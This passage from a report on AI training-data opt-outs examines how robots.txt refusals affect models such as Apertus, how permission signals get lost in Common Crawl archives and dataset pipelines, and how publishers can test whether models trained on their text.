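Researchers applied the robots.txt rules of January 2025 to all the older pages in FineWeb-Edu, a dataset built from Common Crawl. Common Crawl had obeyed each site's robots.txt when it fetched the pages, but many sites had added restrictions later. The researchers checked the rules for eleven crawlers, including GPTBot, CCBot and Google-Extended, and for the wildcard. The sites that lost the most pages were mainly in news, science and technology, and health. The mix of topics and formats hardly changed, apart from a drop in news and science and a rise in personal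 blogs.

The models trained from scratch had 1.5 billion parameters and used 100 billion tokens each. A third model's training data also excluded pages from 1,158 news publishers, whether or not those publishers had opted out, which removed about another 4% of the tokens.

| Training data | Average on ten general tests | Score on MMLU, a test of academic subjects |
|---|---|---|
| All pages | 42.5 | 32.0 |
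| Without refusing sites | 42.8 | 32.0 |
| Also without news publishers | 42.6 | 31.8 |

The model trained without sites that opted out has a tiny overall lead, which comes from one test of pronoun resolution. The model trained on all the pages averages 0.3 points higher on the other nine tests, but neither difference means much.

These tests could also have missed a real loss. MMLU's questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, and models that score only 32% have learned little of what it measures. For that reason alone, removing some of their training sources may make no visible difference.

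On a separate set of factual questions, the model trained without the refusing sites did noticeably worse on facts from tables and lists and on false claims written to mislead a model. Fan and colleagues suggest that science and medical sites supply many of the tables, and that newspaper articles make a model less likely to accept false claims. Removing all the news publishers did not hurt performance on recent or political facts, probably because other sites repeat those facts.

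**Continued training.** The second experiment started with a model already trained without pages from sites that opted out, then added some of those pages in the last stage of training. This takes less compute than training each model from the start, and it simulates a developer who buys a licence late. The table shows the longer version, with 1.6 trillion tokens of earlier training and 100 billion more in the last stage.

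| Pages added back | Test | Without them | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | Facts from Reuters articles | 65.1 | 64.6 |
| News | Facts that change over time | 52.8 | 54.1 |
| Medicine | Biomedical research questions | 61.4 | 63.0 |
| Medicine | Public-health and science claims | 44.5 | 46.9 |
| Mathematics and science | School and college science | 90.0 | 90.0 |

Only the medical pages improved both of their tests by more than the scores normally varied. Adding mathematics and science pages, for example, moved the test of changing facts by almost a point in the other direction, so the news result may be chance.

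The larger effect for medicine may reflect how much text the medical sites supplied rather than how hard they are to replace. The nine medical sites, among them WebMD and the medical journal publisher JAMA Network, supplied about 10 billion tokens, while the ten news sites supplied about 1 billion and the six mathematics and science sites 1.4 billion. The news pages may have made no clear difference because there were so few of them.

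The models trained without sites that had opted out also reproduced slightly less of the *New York Times* word for word. They correctly answered 27.5% of 1,000 four-option questions about its articles, compared with 28.9% for the model trained on everything. Both scores are near the 25% expected from guessing, so the difference is weak evidence of lost knowledge.

### Apertus

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two models whose developers honoured opt-outs at a much larger scale. EPFL, ETH Zürich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre trained the models, which have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. The team shares several members with Fan's team.

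They ranked web domains by how much text each contributed, then took the top million for English and the top million for other languages. They downloaded the robots.txt of every domain they could still reach in January 2025 and removed the disallowed pages from all crawls between 2013 and 2024. If a site had no available robots.txt, they kept its pages.

The filter removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the tokens in other languages. This slightly reduced the share of English text, but the team's decision to give about 40% of the training data to other languages affected the mix far more.

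Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that Apertus was the strongest fully open model on multilingual tests when they released it in September 2025. "Fully open" means that they published the model, the training code and the means to rebuild the data. In several settings, Apertus also beat models whose makers publish only the parameters. A developer can evidently honour opt-outs retroactively and still build a useful large model.

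Apertus does not show how much honouring opt-outs reduces a model's performance, because nobody trained a second 70-billion-parameter model with the refused pages included. The team also filtered out toxic text and used a training method that discourages word-for-word recall, and either choice could have affected the scores. The opt-out filter dates from January 2025, before Shoptet and many others opted out.

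Some developers have since adopted similar methods. *EngGPT2* (2026), a technical report on a model from the company Engineering, describes filters to reduce copyrighted material and a way for rightsholders to opt out of future models. It presents these as part of the company's compliance with the EU's AI Act.

### Do opt-outs make models worse?

The direct evidence so far is that small models have lost little general knowledge and some medical knowledge because of opt-outs. Two later experiments suggest that large models would lose more, though neither tested opt-outs.

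In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from training data and found that the effect grew with model size. Their largest filtered models performed on medical text as though they had been trained with about 7,000 times less computing power. Fan's experiments could therefore understate the medical gap in a model fifty times as large. But Rathi and Radford tried to remove all medical content, while opt-outs exclude only the content of sites that use them.

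Developers usually discard low-quality web pages, but *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) found that with enough computing power and limited data, a model does best if the developer discards nothing. This suggests that losing even low-quality pages to opt-outs would hurt a company that has already used most of the available text. Mohri also found that large models tolerate poor text well, which weakens the concern that a higher share of bad pages will make them worse. The experiments do not show whether models trained on a higher share of bad pages repeat false claims more often.

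Developers also have ways to make up for refused pages.

Fan and colleagues looked for documents that shared a run of 50 words or word fragments with the *New York Times*. These made up 0.354% of the unfiltered dataset and still 0.267% of the filtered one, often because blogs had republished the articles. If the local blog copies the flood-barrier article and allows every crawler, a filter based on web addresses keeps the copy, so the model can still learn the article's content even though the newspaper refused.

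**Older crawls.** Existing datasets do not shrink when a site opts out. *Web Crawler Restrictions* found that more than 20% of the sampled FineWeb-Edu tokens from before 2024 came from pages that blocked Common Crawl by August 2025. That is well above Fan's 8%, partly because the sample covered only popular domains. A developer who uses the old files unchanged still has those pages, but a new crawl will lack the latest pages from the same sites. Opt-outs therefore mainly reduce the recent knowledge in training data, which an assistant can often get by retrieving a page.

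A developer can regain the most valuable pages by licensing them. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal*, *The Times*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde* blocked other popular AI crawlers but allowed OpenAI's. Licensing looks especially suitable for filling the medical gap, since so much of the missing text in Fan's experiment came from nine websites.

Developers can also train on synthetic text, which is written by a model. The Apertus team used some for instructions and tasks. Synthetic text can provide more examples of a style or skill, but not information about events its source model never learned about. None of these experiments tested synthetic text as a replacement for pages excluded by opt-outs.

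Some evidence suggests that opt-outs weaken a model in fields where a few refusing sites hold much of the good text. The evidence does not support the broader claim that the refusals in place in January 2025 make models worse in general. FineWeb shows no general decline in quality either. The share of its text that passes the educational filter rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards.

### Who bears the loss

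A refusal costs each developer a different amount, depending on which names the site lists and where the developer gets its pages. IPTC's 2026 scan gives these rates for news publishers:

| Crawler | Operator | Publishers blocking it |
|---|---|---|
| CCBot | Common Crawl | 41.3% |
| GPTBot | OpenAI | 38.1% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | 37.5% |
| Meta-ExternalAgent | Meta | 30.5% |
| Google-Extended | Google | 29.9% |
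| AI2Bot | Ai2, a non-profit research institute | 16.7% |

CCBot's refusal rate affects Ai2 more than the apparently low rate for Ai2's own crawler, because Ai2 built Dolma largely from Common Crawl's archive. CCBot's rate also matters more for FineWeb and the models that rely on it, including Apertus. University teams rarely have the money to crawl the web themselves or to license a newspaper's archive. OpenAI faces nearly as many refusals as Common Crawl, but it runs its own crawler and has bought access to some of the publishers that refuse everyone else.

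Less prominent companies may gain an advantage because site owners do not think to name them. In the 2024 audit, among sites that refused at least one of the organisations, 91.5% refused OpenAI and 83.4% refused Common Crawl, but only about 52% each refused Cohere and Meta. A project that obeys refusals aimed at any organisation on the list, as Fan's team did, gives up pages that a company can keep if it obeys only the refusals that name it.

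Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) found in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* that bots complied less often as the rules became stricter. A company that ignores a newspaper's refusal can train on articles that its more careful competitors leave out, and outsiders can't easily find out unless it publishes its data. Open projects do publish theirs, so they are the easiest to hold to their promises.

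Blocking CCBot also harms people who don't train models, since researchers in many fields have reportedly cited Common Crawl in more than 10,000 articles. The shared training token could reduce this harm, because the newspaper could admit CCBot again and still refuse training. But the refusal would protect the newspaper's articles only if everyone who trains on the archive checks for it.

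## Tracking permissions from the crawl to the trained model

A refusal to allow AI training works only if it reaches the people who assemble the training data. They often start months after the crawl, using files that another organisation collected. Common Crawl is the best-known supplier of such files. Filtered pages from its archive made up 60% of the training mix for OpenAI's GPT-3, according to Search Engine Journal's *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content*.

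### What Common Crawl's archive keeps

Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, obeys robots.txt, including requests to slow down, and honours "nofollow" marks on links (Common Crawl, *Frequently Asked Questions*).

Suppose the regional newspaper had disallowed GPTBot but forgotten CCBot. Common Crawl could then archive the flood-barrier article, and OpenAI could download it from the archive without sending GPTBot to the newspaper's site. The same could happen if the newspaper disallowed CCBot in March but CCBot had fetched the article in February.

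Common Crawl's full record of a page contains the server's whole response, while a smaller file contains only the text. A later user may therefore be able to find the newspaper's signals in one file but not the other.

| Signal | Full record | Plain-text file |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt rules | Stored in a separate folder | Missing |
| HTTP header, such as Content-Usage | Present | Missing |
| Tag in the page, such as `tdm-reservation` | Present | Missing |
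| TDMRep file on the server | Missing | Missing |
| Opt-out in Google's Search Console | Missing | Missing |

Since August 2016, Common Crawl has published the robots.txt files it collects. These contain the rules for every crawler, so a developer could look up the newspaper's rules for GPTBot, or for the shared training token, around the time of the crawl. The TDMRep file is missing because CCBot fetched no extra file except robots.txt, as *A Further Look Into the Prevalence of Various ML Opt–Out Protocols* (Xue, 2024) explained. Common Crawl has since marked that post as obsolete, so CCBot's practice may have changed.

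Most signals disappear when software extracts the text. The plain-text file still gives the page's address and crawl date, which are enough for a developer to go back and find the rules. A developer who doesn't will see an article with no refusal attached. Vaughan (2026), who works at Common Crawl, calls this "downgrade by removal" in *Defining Machine Readability for Usage Preferences and Policy Expression*. Software that receives the text cannot tell whether the publisher never stated a preference or someone removed it along the way.

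### Copies, resale and dataset release

Web archives contain many copies of the same text, and developers usually keep one and delete the rest. This step, deduplication, can change which signal applies. Suppose the archive contains the flood-barrier article from the newspaper, which refuses training, and from the local blog, which allows it:

- If the developer removes refused pages before deduplicating, the blog's copy stays in the dataset.
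- If the developer deduplicates first and keeps the blog's copy, the article also stays.
- If the developer deduplicates first and keeps the newspaper's copy, the later filter removes it, and the article is gone.

The result can therefore depend on the order of two technical steps and an arbitrary choice between copies. A developer could avoid this by collecting the signals from all copies and applying the strictest one, as Keller and Thomson propose for conflicting statements about one asset. But then anyone could remove an article from training data by copying it to a site that refuses training. To prevent that, the developer would need to know which copy is the original.

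Signals also disappear when one organisation passes a dataset to another. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in the second generation of the Swiss Apertus models, which accept images and sound as well as text. Some image datasets include the address of the page where each picture appeared, so the team could check that site's robots.txt. Others include only the address of the server that hosts the picture, or the name of an earlier dataset. For these, the team recorded that it could not apply opt-outs by domain, and it did not treat the hosting company as the owner of the pictures.

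Even when page addresses were available, most pictures went unchecked. The team behind MINT-1T, a large collection, removed the roughly 2% of pictures that came from sites known to refuse. Keeping only pictures from sites whose robots.txt the team had on file would have removed about 96%, so more than nine-tenths of the collection passed the filter because the team had no information about the site.

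A buyer of scraped pages has the same difficulty. Even if it is willing to follow permission signals, it cannot look them up unless the seller supplies each page's address and date.

### Requests to remove archived pages

A newspaper that disallows Common Crawl's CCBot stays out of future crawls, but its older articles remain in the archive. Search Engine Journal reports that in November 2025 *The Atlantic* found material from Danish publishers and the *New York Times* still in the archive, although Common Crawl had agreed to remove it. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Skrenta (2025), who directs Common Crawl, denied that it had lied to publishers and said it cannot edit its archive files without breaking their integrity. Instead, it leaves the addresses out of later crawls and hides them from its public search tools.

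The newspaper may therefore find no captures when it searches the index for the flood-barrier article, even though the old file still contains the text. Skrenta acknowledges that such a result "reflects how indices are generated, not what is stored internally".

That explanation is hard to reconcile with what Common Crawl told some publishers. The Danish Rights Alliance asked Common Crawl to remove content in July 2024, and that December a lawyer for Common Crawl wrote that "approximately 50% of this content has been removed", according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims*. Common Crawl gave other publishers figures of 50%, 70% and then 80%. These figures make sense if they count addresses hidden from the index, but a publisher would naturally read them as deletions.

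News Media Alliance's *Letter to Common Crawl* (2026) reports that some members had waited more than two and a half years for removal, although Common Crawl's terms of use reserve the right to remove content at any time and for any reason. Deletion therefore seems possible but costly, and it would change files that researchers expect to stay the same. In June, another trade body, Digital Content Next, sent a cease-and-desist letter saying that Common Crawl had told some publishers it was complying, then later blamed technical costs and delays for incomplete removal.

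Common Crawl publishes a list of sites whose owners have sent it legal opt-out requests. It started the list because many users of the archive did not know about those requests (Common Crawl, 2025). Tobitt (2026) reports in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* that one entry covers more than 900 news websites. Developers can use the list to remove the listed sites from every past crawl. But the News Media Alliance objects that the list includes no instruction to do so, and that Common Crawl's terms do not prohibit AI training and instead make users responsible for any legal claims that result.

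### Which date should count?

Publishers often refuse training after a crawler has collected their pages. Google announced Google-Extended on September 28, 2023. Xue found no mention of it in 20 million robots.txt files from a preparatory crawl that October, but found 317,232 mentions in 30 million files from December. A developer who applies the October rules to pages collected in October will miss nearly all of those refusals.

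Suppose again that a crawler fetches the flood-barrier article in February, the newspaper refuses training in March, and a developer starts training in April.

| Signal the developer applies | What happens to the February copy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The one in force at the crawl | Stays in | Ignores every later refusal |
| The one in force when the developer builds the dataset, applied to all older crawls | Removed, if the developer builds the dataset after the refusal | Misses refusals between that day and training |
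| The one in force when training starts | Removed | Requires a new check of every site before each training run |

The IETF vocabulary does not specify which of these dates to use. Keller and Thomson state that their draft does not address "if, how, or when" anyone should follow a preference.

Fan and colleagues note that Common Crawl enforces opt-outs only at the time of crawling. The Apertus team applied robots.txt files from January 2025 to all the older crawls. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that the team used this filter on every dataset, including collections of mathematics pages. A newspaper that first opted out in March 2025 would still have been too late for the first Apertus models, released that September.

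Apertus 1.5 follows the same method, but Xu and colleagues continued training the first models rather than starting from scratch, using about 4 trillion more tokens for the smaller model and 2 trillion for the larger. If a site refused after January 2025, the team could keep its pages out of the new data, but whatever the first models had learned from those pages carried over. Retroactively filtering the dataset doesn't remove that learning; the model would have to be trained from scratch on the filtered data.

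A retroactive rule also gives the current owner of a domain control over pages published by previous owners. If the newspaper closes and someone else buys its domain, the new owner's robots.txt determines whether the old articles can be used. If nobody takes over the domain, the file disappears, and the articles count as usable under the Apertus rule. A developer who wants to respect the original publisher's wishes would have to check both the archived robots.txt and the current one, and exclude the page if either disallows it.

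### Why a finished model cannot drop a page

Unlike a dataset, a model has no separate entry for each page. Each batch of training text slightly changes many parameters, and each change builds on the earlier ones, so by the end of training no group of parameters corresponds to the flood-barrier article.

To be certain of removing the article's influence, a developer has to return to a version of the model saved before the article's first use and repeat the training without it. Apertus was trained on 15 trillion tokens in five stages. If the article appeared only in the last stage, the team would have to repeat up to 1.5 trillion tokens, a tenth of the total. If it appeared in the first stage, they might have to repeat nearly everything. No developer could afford to do this for each refusal, so in practice a refusal takes effect only with the next model.

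Cheaper methods, known as unlearning, adjust a trained model so that it no longer produces certain material. They may stop a chatbot from reciting the article, but the model can still contain what it learned from the text.

### Should preferences travel with a model?

Many companies build products on models that someone else trained, often after fine-tuning them. The model file they download contains parameters but no record of the pages used in training. A short passage in Keller and Thomson's draft would require a developer who follows training preferences to pass them on when distributing the model. The developer could describe the full range of preferences attached to the training data, or state which uses of the model are consistent with them. The AIPREF group has not decided whether to keep this passage.

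For an ordinary chatbot model, this would reveal little. The vocabulary has three categories with three possible values each, which makes 27 combinations. Nine of those disallow AI training, so at most 18 remain, and the developer could list them all in a few lines without naming any site.

Tracking permissions matters more for models that companies train for search, because `train-ai=n, search=y` permits such models only within a search application. Suppose a search company trains a ranking model on pages with these settings and sells it to another firm, which fine-tunes it to write articles. The buyer is then breaking the condition, but can't know this unless the seller passes the condition on.

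A statement that accompanies a model can get lost, just as a page's signal can, if another company fine-tunes the model and publishes its version without the statement. Distributors can make this less likely. For example, anyone who downloads Apertus 1.5 must first accept an acceptable-use policy, and the team uses the same channel to send updates to those who deploy the model.

### What a usable record would contain

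To show that it followed a refusal, a developer needs a record for each page. For the flood-barrier article, it might look like this:

```
Address:          https://example.com/news/flood-barrier
Fetched:          10 February 2027, by CCBot
Signal at fetch:  robots.txt checked, no usage preference found
Signal later:     1 April 2027, "Content-Usage: train-ai=n, search=y"
Interpretation:   training disallowed, AI use unknown, search allowed
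                  (IETF vocabulary, version 08)
Content hash:     9f2c41...
Licence:          none
Decision:         excluded from training
```

The record has to keep the exact wording of the signal because its meaning can change. Google rewrote its description of Google-Extended while publishers' files stayed the same, and the IETF categories have changed with almost every version. With the original text, an auditor can apply the definition that was current at the time. The record also has to distinguish "checked and found nothing" from "did not check", a difference that text extraction erases.

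The content hash links the record to one version of the article. It helps the developer find exact copies on other sites, but a copy with one word changed will have a different hash. The licence entry is for cases where the newspaper publicly refuses training but privately sells permission.

Such records would be small. At 300 bytes each, the records for a crawl of about three billion pages would take up 900 gigabytes, while Skrenta puts Common Crawl's archive at many petabytes. Storing the records would be easier than persuading everyone who handles the data to keep them attached.

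Current disclosure laws require much less. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission issued a template for this summary in July 2025. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to describe their training datasets.

| Part of the record | EU summary | California |
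|---|---|---|
| Address | The top 10% of scraped domains by amount of content, fewer for small companies | Sources or owners of the datasets |
| Date | Period of collection | Period of collection and date of first use |
| Text of the signal | Not required | Not required |
| Interpretation | General description of how the company respects opt-outs | Not required |
| Content hash | Not required | Not required |
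| Licence | Whether the company has licensed content from rightsholders | Whether the company bought or licensed datasets |

The newspaper might find its domain in an EU summary, since a site with thousands of articles could well be among the largest tenth. The newspaper would then learn that a company scraped its site sometime during a stated period, but not which articles it took or whether the refusal was already in place. The California description might not mention the newspaper at all.

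Apertus shows that a developer can publish far more. Its first release included documentation that follows the EU template, and for version 1.5 the team lists every training dataset with its version and licence. Anyone can download those datasets and search them for the newspaper's address. Publishing this much is still rare. Xu and colleagues write that even the strongest openly released models typically come without their training data, and that the most capable models are available only through their makers' services.

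### What outsiders can test

Without access to the training data, a publisher can only look for traces in the model. One method, membership inference, measures how well the model predicts a text. The tester compares the probabilities that the model assigns to each word of the flood-barrier article with those for similar articles that can't have been in the training data. If the model predicts the flood-barrier article unusually well, the article may have been in that data.

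For a single article, this is weak evidence. A 1,000-token article is one part in 15 billion of the Apertus training data, so training on it once has little effect on the model. The model may also have learned the same sentences from the blog's copy or from quotations elsewhere. The comparison articles are usually newer, so they may seem less predictable only because they discuss events missing from the training data.

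A publisher can get a clearer answer by planting text. The newspaper could write 1,000 versions of an invented sentence, pick one at random and publish only that one. If a model later assigns the published version the highest probability of the 1,000, there was only a one in 1,000 chance of that happening if the model had not been trained on it. The tester needs access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not offer, and has to switch off web search so that the model can't look the sentence up.

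Asking a chatbot to complete the planted sentence is easier, but it can fail to detect that the model was trained on it. Hernández-Cano and colleagues planted passages from old books in the Apertus training data, repeating some up to 128 times. They trained the models with Goldfish loss, which skips some words of each text as prediction targets so that the model does not memorize whole passages. Goldfish loss suppressed word-for-word recall even of passages the model had seen 128 times. If another developer uses the same method, the newspaper could get no match and wrongly conclude that nobody trained on its sentence.

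A planted sentence can also be lost before training, because quality filters may reject the page and deduplication removes repeated copies. A negative result therefore doesn't prove that the company never collected the page. A positive result is stronger evidence, but it doesn't show how the company got the text. To find out whether it came through GPTBot, CCBot or a scraper that didn't identify itself, the newspaper would have to publish the sentence only after its refusal took effect and give each crawler a different version.
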